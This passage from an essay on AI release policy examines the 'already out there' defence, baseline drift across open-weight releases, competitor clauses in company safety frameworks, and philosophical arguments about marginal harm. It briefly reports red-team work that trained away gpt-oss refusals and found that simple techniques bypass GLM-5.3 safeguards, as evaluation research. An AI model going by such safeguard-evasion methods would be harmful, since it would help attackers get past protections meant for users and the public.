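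xAI's exclusion of Illinois offers a way to measure the overall movement between tools. Suppose that before the launch, people in Illinois made 50,000 visits a month to a fixed list of other cloning services, and people in a group of similar states made 200,000. After the launch, the figures are 60,000 and 210,000. Visits from Illinois grew by 20 percent, so without the launch we would expect 240,000 from the other states. The missing 30,000 visits are an estimate of how many xAI's service replaced. Some people in Illinois will disguise their location, which would make the estimate too low. The service may also be too small to have a visible effect, and the visits would not show what people were making.

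The most direct evidence would come from recordings of fraudulent calls, which banks, phone companies and police could collect and send to the cloning companies. Those companies could check for their own watermarks or match the audio against their records. Over a few years this would show which tools fraudsters use and whether an incumbent's launch changes that. Audio from open-source software would mostly remain unidentified, so researchers would also have to track how many recordings no company could identify.

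They would also have to count the total number of fraudulent recordings, because careless services can produce a smaller share of them while producing more overall. Suppose that careless services produce 80 of every 100 fraudulent recordings before a launch and 60 of every 100 afterwards. The company could say that its safer version was displacing them, but if the total had doubled, the careless services would now be producing 120 fraudulent recordings for every 80 they produced before.

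## How each release becomes the baseline for the next, in open-weight models

Premise (2) of the defence, that the capability is already available, is often true. With open-weight models, it was often a well-funded company that made the capability available. Every company that publishes a model because similar ones exist makes it easier for the next company to use the same premise. *Baseline drift* is the rise in total risk that results when companies compare each release with the last one and each increase is small.

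### How small increases add up

Suppose a rule allows any release that adds no more than 5 percent to the existing risk, and companies then make twenty releases that each add 4 percent. (These figures are invented.) Every release passes because it is compared with the risk after the previous one. But the increases compound, so the total risk ends up at 1.04²⁰, or about 2.2 times where it started. If the rule instead limited the total increase from a fixed starting point to 5 percent, it would stop the second release, because the first two together add 8.2 percent.

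| Releases so far | Total risk (start = 100) | Added by the latest release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104 | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 108 | 4% | 8% |
| 10 | 148 | 4% | 48% |
| 20 | 219 | 4% | 119% |

A moving baseline also lets a large increase in risk pass if it is split into small steps. A company whose new model would add 50 percent at once could instead publish nine successive versions that add about 4.6 percent each, and all nine would pass. This can happen unintentionally, since companies already release models every few weeks. The baseline also rises faster when more companies release models. If ten companies each add 1 percent a month, total risk grows to 3.3 times its starting level in a year, whereas one company's twelve releases alone would raise it by 13 percent.

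*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of developers' safety policies, contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already available. It finds that developers don't consistently specify which they use, and warns that against a post-AI baseline every model can look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. Williams and colleagues compare the process to a frog that fails to notice its water heating up. They add that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of "risk creep". Tse and colleagues make the same point about successive open-weight releases, citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

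Adding up the risk from each release can overstate the total, though. An attacker who has one adequate model gains little from a second, so twenty equally capable models may add hardly more risk than one. Society also adapts. If each release adds 4 percent to the total risk, twenty releases raise it by 119 percent, but only by 19 percent if better defences cut the total by 3 percent after each one. Nobody has good estimates of these numbers, and they must differ from one danger to another. For example, a company can patch its software after a new hacking tool appears, but no update stops strangers from altering a woman's photograph.

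### From GPT-2 to Stable Diffusion

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write passable news stories, and held back the largest version for fear of misuse. It published the smallest of the four sizes immediately and the others over the next nine months. In August two graduate students at Brown University published their own copy of the full-sized model, which they had built with the help of OpenAI's published research. The capability was therefore already public when OpenAI released the original in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

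Image generators went through the same sequence faster. In 2022 OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 on its own servers and used filters to restrict it. That August the startup Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, which did much the same job. Anyone with a decent graphics card could run it at home with the filters off.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted the models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site where people share customised versions of open-weight image models. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439, with 14.9 million downloads in total, an average of about 430 each. Four fifths were LoRA adapters, small add-on files that teach an image model a particular face or style without changing its original weights. According to online guides, making one took as little as 15 minutes on a high-end graphics card.

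Again, a few people uploaded many of the models. One user had uploaded 975, while half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one. The tag also covered people who were hardly famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

The 14.9 million downloads don't measure how many sexual fakes people made. One person can make thousands of pictures with a downloaded model or none, and plenty of fans presumably wanted harmless ones. Only 14.5 percent of the models had the tag "sexy", and 77 had the tag "nude", but uploaders had good reason to avoid such tags because Civitai forbids sexual depictions of real people. The download count also leaves out privately shared models.

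The same data offer a partial test of whether a second release matters. In August 2024 Black Forest Labs, a company founded by some of Stable Diffusion's creators, released the weights of a new image model called Flux. People could already download many celebrity models, so the capability was available, but uploads of such models still jumped that month and reached almost 2,400 in December. In a smaller sample that Hawkins and colleagues checked by hand, the Flux add-ons that imitated real people had about 722,000 downloads on Civitai after roughly five months, compared with 759,000 for the Stable Diffusion ones over their whole existence.

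That sample included only models whose names mentioned Flux or Stable Diffusion, so it must have missed many of the older ones. Flux was also better and cheaper to customise, so it did more than replicate what existed. But an assessor who asked in July 2024 only whether people could already make such models would have answered yes and had no reason to expect the jump.

### From a leak to the cloud

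In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody leaked them by posting a link on 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down but couldn't recall the ones people had downloaded. In July it released a successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use, including businesses. By then a model of this kind was certainly already in circulation, because people had the leaked LLaMA weights.

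In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model that works through problems step by step, under a permissive licence. Few people could run it themselves because its 671 billion parameters required expensive hardware. Within about ten days Microsoft and Amazon were offering it through their cloud services. This was mainstreaming, as with face-swap buttons, and its effects were similarly mixed. A hosted copy may be safer than a downloaded one, but it also lets people use the model without expensive hardware. Tse and colleagues use R1 to argue that a comparison made at the time of release does not settle how much harm will follow. R1's better reasoning, for example, made misuse more practical.

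American companies have since built Chinese models into everyday products. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party jointly investigated Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the three used such models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The committees concluded that businesses choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading American systems.

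The chairmen of both committees are Republicans whose main worry is dependence on China, so their findings are not neutral. But two of their points bear directly on premise (2). They cite federal investigations which found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries to copy the abilities of leading American models. If so, when an American company cites a Chinese model to justify an open release, it is partly citing abilities that its own industry developed. The committees also want the United States to build its own open-weight alternative. A strong American model might reduce the dependence, but it would also become part of the baseline for the next Chinese release.

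### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The release is the best-documented case of a company judging a model partly by what others had already published.

Developers of open models had mostly reported how often a model refused dangerous requests, which reveals little about what it can do once somebody has removed the refusals. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at OpenAI therefore acted as attackers against the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. They assumed an attacker with expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

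They first rewarded the model for answering dangerous requests, which brought refusals close to zero and left its general ability intact. Then they trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they gave it a web browser and specialist material, including laboratory protocols with errors that another model had inserted for it to find. For hacking, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

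They compared the results with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its High threshold, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They also tested a research tool from the American company Perplexity that appeared to run on R1.

| Test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Against existing open models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten know-how in biology | One point better | Level with Kimi K2 |
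| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Written answers on making a biological weapon | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
| Outside tests with the non-profit SecureBio | About the same | 3 to 5 points better than R1 with browsing |
| Professional hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both failed without hints | Not compared |

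Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what people could already download, without significantly advancing the frontier. They had not retrained the rival open models similarly, so the true gap was probably smaller than in the table. For hacking, they compared gpt-oss only with o3, so they did not measure what it added to existing open models. Nothing they tried raised its hacking scores by more than a few points. They estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three quarters of them, and that many attempts would make it harder for an attacker to stay unnoticed on a live system.

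According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its internal safety advisers concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the High threshold in either field. So gpt-oss passed a test of absolute capability as well as a comparison with other open models, which is more than most people who use the "already out there" defence can show.

Outsiders can't fully check the first of those tests. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI said it had adopted nine. One of METR's most urgent recommendations was to publish clear criteria for what counts as High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them. The omission matters because a model slightly weaker than o3 may not have been far below the threshold. METR described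 o3 as close to High, and o3 had beaten the expert baseline in three of four biology tests. Anyone can repeat the comparison with other open models, though, because those models are public.

Wallace and colleagues say that they gave more weight to what the model added beyond existing models than in earlier OpenAI releases, because the company could do little to intervene afterwards. This is a reasonable way to judge what withholding the model would achieve. But a company that can't correct a mistake also needs a wider margin for error, and a small difference from existing models provides no such margin if those models are already close to dangerous. Tse and colleagues therefore suggest setting lower capability thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones. Wallace and colleagues also advised developers to consider absolute risk, in case a series of releases gradually reached High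 or Critical levels without any one of them standing out.

### A year of better open models

A similar series followed in hacking. In August 2025, gpt-oss could not complete any of OpenAI's simulated network attacks without hints, and OpenAI judged every model it had evaluated to be well below its High threshold in that field.

By June 2026 the most capable open-weight model at hacking was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

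In July another Chinese model, Kimi K3, did better still. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American government evaluation, used a simulated company network with no active defenders that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through. Kimi K3 got through 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The leading closed models averaged 28.5 steps.

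Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company delayed publishing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then released them under a permissive licence. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that the model could build complete attacks on its own, as could Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier and released only to trusted defenders. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but others also rate the model highly. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, ranks it first among open-weight models.

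These evaluators used different tests from OpenAI's, so the results don't form a single scale. They also cover only hacking, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from them. Still, the baseline has clearly risen a long way. Releasing a model with GLM-5.3's hacking skills today would add very little to what people can already download, but it would have added far more in August 2025. gpt-oss probably contributed little to this rise, since it was already behind o3 when it was released.

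Costs also fell. Using the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that tasks both models always solved cost $12.50 each with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 each with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later.

### Clauses about competitors

Some companies' safety rules allow for this moving baseline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reserved the right to adjust their safeguards when others lack them. Williams and colleagues collected the wording in force in October 2025.

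| Company and date | When the clause applies | Conditions in the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate it |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Confirm the facts rigorously, judge that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer |
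| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | For example, publicly available models with weaker security have similar capabilities | None stated |

Google DeepMind's clause is about securing the weights against theft. The company reasons that guarding one set of weights achieves little if thieves can get an equally capable set elsewhere. Anthropic similarly argued that if another developer had already passed a threshold without protections, Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small.

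OpenAI's four conditions, all of which it repeated when it announced the framework, are the strictest, but they would not prevent safeguards from gradually weakening. Suppose a company's safeguards stop 95 percent of dangerous requests and an equally capable rival's stop 40 percent. If the company judged that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, it could drop to 45 percent and still be more protective than the rival. If the rival later fell to 20 percent, the company could follow it to 25. The last condition stops a company from becoming the least careful developer, but it lets the least careful developer determine how far all the others may lower their safeguards.

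The clauses also require knowledge that companies may not have. Williams and colleagues point out that in 2025 Anthropic was unsure whether its own model, Claude Opus 4, had passed one of the company's thresholds, and applied the stricter protections while it worked this out. A rival's closed model is even harder to judge, because much of its protection can't be seen from outside. Open-weight models are easier to judge, because anybody can test them and users can clearly remove their safeguards. The clauses are therefore most likely to apply after an open-weight release, whose effects nobody can reverse.

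The idea spread quickly between companies. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic adopted a much broader clause in October 2024. Google DeepMind added its own version in February 2025, and OpenAI did so in April. The companies may not have copied one another, since all three faced the same competition and DeepSeek had published R1 in January 2025. But each clause made it easier for the next company to present its own as normal practice.

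Anthropic has since gone further, replacing its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0 in February (Anthropic, 2026). According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the change abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. Anthropic's reason was that, given the competition, following this principle blindly would not make the world safer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. OpenAI (2026) confirmed that its April 2025 framework was still the foundation in May 2026, though the company is now revising it.

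GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the same research centre as Williams and colleagues, raises the concern that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It also concludes that being honest about constraints is better than making commitments a company won't keep. That seems right, but a promise that lapses when competitors don't match it protects people less as competition intensifies.

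Companies can also copy each other's precautions. Z.ai's two-week delay resembled the staged release of GPT-2, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners evaluated the model in the meantime. Three months later, Z.ai helped write the risk framework by Tse and colleagues, which recommends considering staged releases and cites GLM-5.3 as an example. The delay gave outsiders some time to test the model, but Fasano and colleagues easily got past its safeguards, which suggests that Z.ai reproduced the procedure of a staged release better than the protection it is meant to provide.

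### The case for a moving baseline

The argument behind these clauses has force whether or not pointing at others is a valid moral excuse, because safeguards on one model do little once an equally capable model is freely available.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a hosted model's filter stops 95 of 100 would-be attackers a month and wrongly refuses 2,000 people who work in computer security. Somebody then publishes an equally capable open-weight model. If 90 of the 95 attackers switch to it, the filter now stops only 5 a month but still wrongly refuses 2,000 honest users. A company that still used the world before the open release as its baseline would credit the filter with stopping all 95. Moving the baseline corrects this error, and the company might then reasonably relax the filter. Some of those 2,000 people would then use the model to fix the flaws that attackers are looking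 for.

But this assumes that the 90 attackers are able to switch to the open model. Tse and colleagues note that misuse of the largest open-weight models is concentrated among people with resources, and GLM-5.3, at 320 billion parameters, is too big for an ordinary laptop. If only 20 of the 95 attackers could use it, the filter would still stop 75 people a month, and relaxing the filter would do real damage. A cloud company can quickly increase the number of attackers able to use the model by offering it as a service.

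The argument also works only once an equal model has appeared. While Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, trusted defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before GLM-5.3 arrived, according to Fasano and colleagues. The restriction could not last, but five months was long enough to be useful. Defenders would have lost that time if Anthropic had decided in April 2026 that restricting the model was pointless because others would soon match it. AISI likewise describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders, and each restriction gives them less of it as the gap narrows.

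A moving baseline therefore helps a company judge whether a particular safeguard is still worth having, but it is a poor guide to whether the total risk is tolerable. A company can measure both. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. Tse and colleagues want open-weight developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold. Under either proposal, a company could still release a model that makes no difference to the risk, but it would be harder to overlook many small increases that add up.

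### Why nobody can withdraw weights

X could restrict Grok in a day because the model ran on servers the company controlled. But once people have copied a model's weights, a corrected version helps only if they install it, and those who want the fault will keep the old version.

Runway, which had published the popular version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion, deleted the weights from the model-hosting site Hugging Face in August 2024. Other people put copies back up, and Hawkins and colleagues found a few months later that version 1.5 was getting more than 3 million downloads a month there.

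For hosted services, the baseline can fall as well as rise. It fell slightly when OpenAI closed Sora. With open weights it hardly ever falls, although a model can become less dangerous as defences improve. This makes testing errors more serious. Suppose tests miss a grave danger in 2 percent of models. Over twenty releases, there is a 33 percent chance that at least one such model gets through. If that model ran only on its developer's servers, the developer could withdraw it once somebody noticed the danger, but if its weights were public, it would stay in circulation and the next developer could cite it as evidence that the capability was already available.

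## Responsibility for harm that others would have caused anyway

According to premise (1) of the defence, only the difference a release makes should count for or against it. The flood of pictures on X suggests that releases change the total amount of harm, but suppose that one doesn't. A man uses a large company's app to make a fake nude of a colleague. If the app had refused, he would have made the same picture on a small website ten minutes later and shown it to the same people. The colleague is no worse off than she would have been without the app, so under premise (1) the company is not responsible for the harm.

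Philosophers have argued about cases like this for half a century, usually with examples about weapons, votes and torture. They disagree mainly about whether an act can be wrong because of a harm that would have happened without it.

### The scientist and the stolen beans

Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, considers a scientist who is offered a job developing weapons. The scientist thinks it would be better if nobody did this work, but knows that somebody equally able will take the job if they refuse it. The case for accepting goes like this:

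1. An act is wrong only if it makes the outcome worse.
2. The weapons will be developed whether or not this scientist takes the job.
3. So taking the job does not make the outcome worse.
4. So taking the job is not wrong.

Glover took the first step seriously and looked for flaws in the third. People who argue this way tend to count only the direct result and forget side effects, such as a refusal's influence on other people. Glover wrote that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less".

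Another of Glover's examples concerns harms too small to notice. A hundred armed bandits enter a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. A week later the bandits have moral doubts about this, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. Each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, because no villager could notice the loss of one bean, but the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover concludes that if it takes a hundred such acts to cause a noticeable harm, each act causes a hundredth of it. A bandit who takes one bean from each of a hundred people has therefore done as much harm as one who steals a whole lunch.

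The bean example does not refute the scientist's argument, however. Hunger comes in degrees, so each bandit can be assigned a fraction of the harm, but someone else will take the weapons job if the scientist refuses, so refusing does not even slightly reduce the weapons built. Refusing could then change the outcome only through its side effects, and it may have none if the scientist declines quietly, citing family reasons. Somebody could still refuse simply to avoid taking part. Glover named this attitude after the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said that a lie might come into the world, "but not through me". The attitude directly denies premise (1), but acting on it does not help the people the weapons will kill.

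### What people do together

Parfit (1984) argues in *Reasons and Persons* that it is a mistake to look only at the effects of single acts. Suppose that X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shot made a difference, given the other, so if we judge each person only by the difference they made, neither acted wrongly. Parfit calls this conclusion absurd. He proposes that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

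This needs a rule about who belongs to the group, since otherwise it could include a bystander. Under Parfit's rule, the group is the smallest one for which the victim would have escaped harm if every member had acted differently. X and Y both belong to it, but the dancer Fred Astaire, Parfit's example of somebody irrelevant, does not, because adding him makes the group larger than necessary.

Parfit's best-known case extends the idea to tiny effects. A thousand torturers each have one victim and a switch. One turn of the switch makes no noticeable difference to the pain, but each torturer turns it a thousand times, and by the end of the day their victim is in agony. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns all thousand switches once. The victims suffer exactly as much as before, but no torturer has made anybody's pain noticeably worse.

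Parfit thinks each of these "harmless torturers" acts as wrongly as before. Under his principle, a person acts wrongly if people will suffer when enough members of a group act the same way and will suffer most when all of them do, and if the person knows this and believes that enough others will join in. He also believes that pain can grow by amounts too small to notice, so each torturer could be condemned for the total pain they add. But he prefers to rely on what the group does, because many people reject the other argument. They think, for instance, that a lone torturer does nothing wrong by giving one unnoticeable turn to victims already in pain from natural causes.

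Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, objects that it is unclear how a group's duty becomes an individual's. If a group ought to act differently, it does not follow that each member ought to, and a member's own duties may require the opposite.

Parfit's rule about membership also has an awkward consequence. In one of his cases, X has tricked a man into drinking a poison that will soon kill him painfully. Y can save someone else's life by an act that will, as a side effect, kill the poisoned man immediately and painlessly. Y does this only because the man is already dying. X alone is the smallest group, since Y would not have acted without the poison, and Parfit concludes that Y does the right thing. This is easy to accept because Y saves a life. But suppose Y kills the dying man for his watch, and would never have killed a healthy man for it. Most of us would condemn Y, but the principle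 does not, because X is still the whole group.

### The chance of making a difference

Kagan thinks we can explain what is wrong in such cases without giving up the idea that only differences matter, as long as we count the chance of making one. His main example is a butcher who orders another 25 chickens whenever 25 have been sold. Most customers' purchases change nothing. But a customer who doesn't know how many chickens the shop will sell has a 1 in 25 chance of causing an extra order, and the order means suffering for 25 birds:

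1/25 × 25 chickens = 1 chicken

On average, then, buying a chicken causes one chicken's worth of suffering, as it would if the butcher ordered each bird individually. If that suffering outweighs the good of the meal, buying chicken does more harm than good on average, even though any single purchase will probably do no harm.

Kagan argues that the torturers are in the same position. If a victim were asked after each turn of the switch whether they were in pain, they would say no before the first turn and yes after the thousandth, so their answer must change at some point. The change may be slight, perhaps from reporting mild discomfort ten times in a hundred to eleven. But at least one turn affects how the victim feels, and a torturer who doesn't know which turn that is risks adding to the victim's pain.

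The calculation depends on how much the customer knows, so the objection to a purchase can weaken or disappear. Kagan imagines a reliable informant who tells a customer that the shop will sell exactly 66 other chickens that day. A 67th purchase then changes nothing, because the butcher will place two orders either way. Kagan accepts that someone who judges acts by their results has no objection to this purchase, apart from any effect on other people's habits. Partial knowledge can also weaken the objection. If a customer knows that the chance of causing an order is only 1 in 1,000, the expected harm falls to a fortieth of a chicken.

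Counting the torturers' pleasure can also change whether the torture is judged wrong. Suppose a thousand torturers share one victim, and each gains pleasure slightly greater than a thousandth of the victim's suffering. Their combined pleasure then outweighs the suffering, so by this calculation each of them acts permissibly. People who find this monstrous will want an objection to the torture that does not depend on adding up pleasure and suffering.

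### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, describes a voter who thinks of her vote as real progress towards her candidate's victory, although she has no impression that it will decide the result. If somebody presses her on this, she may fall back on other reasons, such as her duty as a citizen. Nefsky thinks her original thought was getting something right. The argument can be put in four steps:

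1. An act can be part of what causes an outcome even if it does not make the difference between that outcome and another.
2. The act is superfluous if there is no longer any chance that the outcome will fail to happen for lack of such acts.
3. While that chance remains, the act can help to bring the outcome about.
4. That gives people a reason to perform the act if the outcome is good, and a reason not to if it is bad.

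On this view, as Nefsky says elsewhere, someone can play a non-superfluous part in what happens without individually making a difference. When each torturer reaches for the button, the victims might still be spared severe pain if enough torturers refuse, so pressing it helps to cause the pain.

The obvious worry is about the fourth step. If the candidate will win or lose regardless of one vote, the voter could spend the hour visiting a sick friend and the election would go no worse. Calling the vote "help" does not show what would be lost without it. In *What is the point of helping?*, Fanciullo argues that Nefsky's account gives the wrong results in a certain range of cases, and that we may therefore have no reason to help in any case. He adds that even if we sometimes have a reason to act when we seem unable to make a difference, it cannot be the one Nefsky gives.

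### An identical fake and a changing norm

These arguments count less against a company in the case of the man and his colleague than its critics might expect. Glover's fractions don't apply, because the woman suffers one whole harm either way. There is no expected harm on Kagan's calculation, because we have stipulated that the man would otherwise have gone to the website. The company's contribution looks superfluous on Nefsky's account, because the lack of an app could no longer prevent the picture from being made.

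The critic's best argument relies on Parfit's principle, but the principle needs adjusting. On a strict reading, the smallest group is the man alone, because there would have been no picture if he had held back. Most people think suppliers can share responsibility with their customers, so we might apply the principle only to suppliers. The company and the website then form the group, but only if the company would have released its app without the website. Like the thief who takes a dying man's watch, a company that released its app only because the website existed would not be responsible under this principle.

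A critic who holds the company responsible here must therefore assume that someone can be responsible for a harm to a person they have left no worse off. This assumption is plausible in the case of the two gunmen, but people reasonably disagree about it.

A critic worried about norms doesn't need it. Suppose twenty companies add undressing features over several years, and together they turn a disgraceful practice into an ordinary one. No single launch has an effect large enough for a survey to detect. This could happen in two ways, and in both, each launch makes a difference.

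The change could be gradual. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10 million people know of such a tool and each launch raises the share who misuse it by 0.01 percentage points. Each launch then produces 1,000 more misusers, and all twenty produce 20,000. Or the change could be sudden, with no effect until one launch shifts opinion enough to produce all 20,000 at once. A company that has no idea which launch will do this has a 1 in 20 chance of causing it, which again comes to 1,000 people on average. Under premise (1), the difference a release makes counts, so these people count. The critic only has to accept that an effect can be real even if it is too small to measure.

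This argument assumes that launches change norms, and the evidence for that is thin. The argument also weakens with time. If everybody already regarded fake nudes as normal, another launch would change nothing, and the company would be in the same position as the one whose user could have gone to a website instead. Parfit has a parallel case about doing good, in which people pour water into a cart for thirsty men in a desert. Somebody who arrives when the cart is full has no moral reason to add another pint, because it will only overflow.

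Nefsky's test is whether the outcome could still fail to happen. For fake nudes, it clearly could. In the ten-country survey, respondents in every country firmly rejected the idea that victims shouldn't be upset, so companies that release undressing tools now can't claim that the norm against fake nudes has already gone.

### What courts do when two causes each suffice

Lawyers face the same problem when several people injure somebody. Under their usual test of causation, the *but-for test*, a defendant caused an injury if it would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. This works well when one driver hits one cyclist, but it fails in the standard classroom example, in which two people carelessly start separate fires that merge and burn down a house. Either fire alone would have destroyed the house, so each defendant can truthfully say that it would have burned anyway, and the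 owner recovers nothing. To avoid this, courts in many places make an exception, for instance by asking whether each fire was a substantial factor in the damage.

Williams and colleagues apply this to AI companies with an example about asbestos. A worker spends a career at five mines, none of which provides protection. Exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. If one company had taken precautions, the other four would still have made the worker ill, so each can say it added nothing to the risk. Yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable.

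The example also raises a problem for Parfit's rule. The worker would have stayed healthy only if at least four of the five companies had provided protection, and there are five possible groups of four. The rule therefore doesn't pick out a single smallest group to blame, yet it would be very odd to conclude that nobody is to blame. Parfit recognised that his rule needs an addition for such cases.

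Williams and colleagues suggest that liability of this kind could arise when several models contribute to harming one person, for example through non-consensual intimate imagery. They present this as a risk in principle, not a full legal analysis. They also point out that a company that weakens its safeguards because a competitor's are weaker will struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable, since it had already recognised the danger when it installed them.

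The case of the man with two tools to choose from differs from the miner's. All five mines exposed the worker, but the man never used the website on his colleague's photograph. The website is like a sixth mine where the worker would have gone if the others had been closed. Courts are generally unsympathetic to the excuse that someone else would have caused the same harm. A driver who runs somebody over usually cannot escape liability by proving that the next car would have done it, though the point may affect the damages. Unlike the driver, a software company did not cause the injury directly, so the woman would also have to show that the company had a legal duty to prevent what its customer did.

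The law's exceptions don't prove that premise (1) is false as a moral claim. Courts also have to compensate victims and discourage carelessness, and they could do neither if each wrongdoer could escape liability by pointing to the others.

### Two careless laboratories

Some critics of marginal risk compare AI companies with laboratories that work on dangerous pathogens. Suppose a laboratory's security is so bad that it has a 1 percent chance each month of starting a pandemic. It then learns that another laboratory is equally careless. This does not make the first laboratory's conduct acceptable.

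The comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks other people's recklessness is by itself an excuse. But it doesn't test premise (1), because the laboratory makes a large difference to the risk. One such laboratory has about an 11 percent chance of starting a pandemic within a year, and two have about a 21 percent chance between them, so even someone who counted only the added risk would close either one.

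The case is harder if the laboratories are much more dangerous. If each has an 80 percent chance of starting a pandemic within a year, the chance of a pandemic is 96 percent with two laboratories and 99.2 percent with three. Each of the three can then say that it adds only 3.2 percentage points, although together they make a pandemic almost certain. The more such laboratories there are, the less risk each one adds. But 3.2 percentage points is an enormous risk when the outcome is a pandemic, so somebody who accepts premise (1) could still condemn all three.

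The comparison fits some harms from software better than others. Each additional laboratory adds to the risk of disaster, and each new chatbot similarly adds to the risk of bad medical advice for people who would not otherwise have asked. But a second undressing app adds no risk if the man using it would have made the same picture anyway.

Biologists also sometimes reason as the companies do. Williams and colleagues note that when several laboratories already handle a virus, people may consider the added risk from one more fairly low, whereas a new pathogen would be harder to justify. But those laboratories, unlike frontier AI companies, are strictly regulated. By contrast, Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

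### What a refusal costs

Refusing to release a capability may deprive other people of a large benefit even when it does nothing for the victims. Suppose that a voice-cloning service would let 1,000 patients speak in their own voices again, and that every fraudster who would use it has another tool that works just as well. A company that refuses to launch the service avoids taking part in the frauds, but it doesn't prevent them, and the patients don't get their voices back.

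Parfit's examples support both this reply and the critics. In one, a hundred miners are trapped, and it takes four people standing on a platform to raise the lift that will save them. Four others are ready to do it. You can join them, or go elsewhere and save ten people by yourself. Someone who wanted credit for a share of the hundred might join the four, and the ten would die. Parfit says you should go where you make a difference. If that is right about doing good, the critic has to explain why a company shouldn't reason the same way about harm.

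The same reasoning also limits how much credit the company can claim. Parfit imagines a choice between saving one person's life, which somebody else will certainly save if you don't, and saving another person's arm, which only you can save. You should save the arm, because the life is safe either way. Likewise, if 900 of the 1,000 patients could get their voices back from an existing product, the company should credit its launch with helping only 100.

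The importance of premise (1) therefore depends on the product. An undressing tool has almost no legitimate use, so very little would be lost by refusing to release one, and even a weak reason not to take part in abuse would justify refusing. For voice cloning, a critic would have to show that the company's involvement in fraud that would happen anyway outweighs a large benefit to patients. That is much harder to show, and a ban on all such products would probably be a mistake.

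### Does influence bring extra duties?

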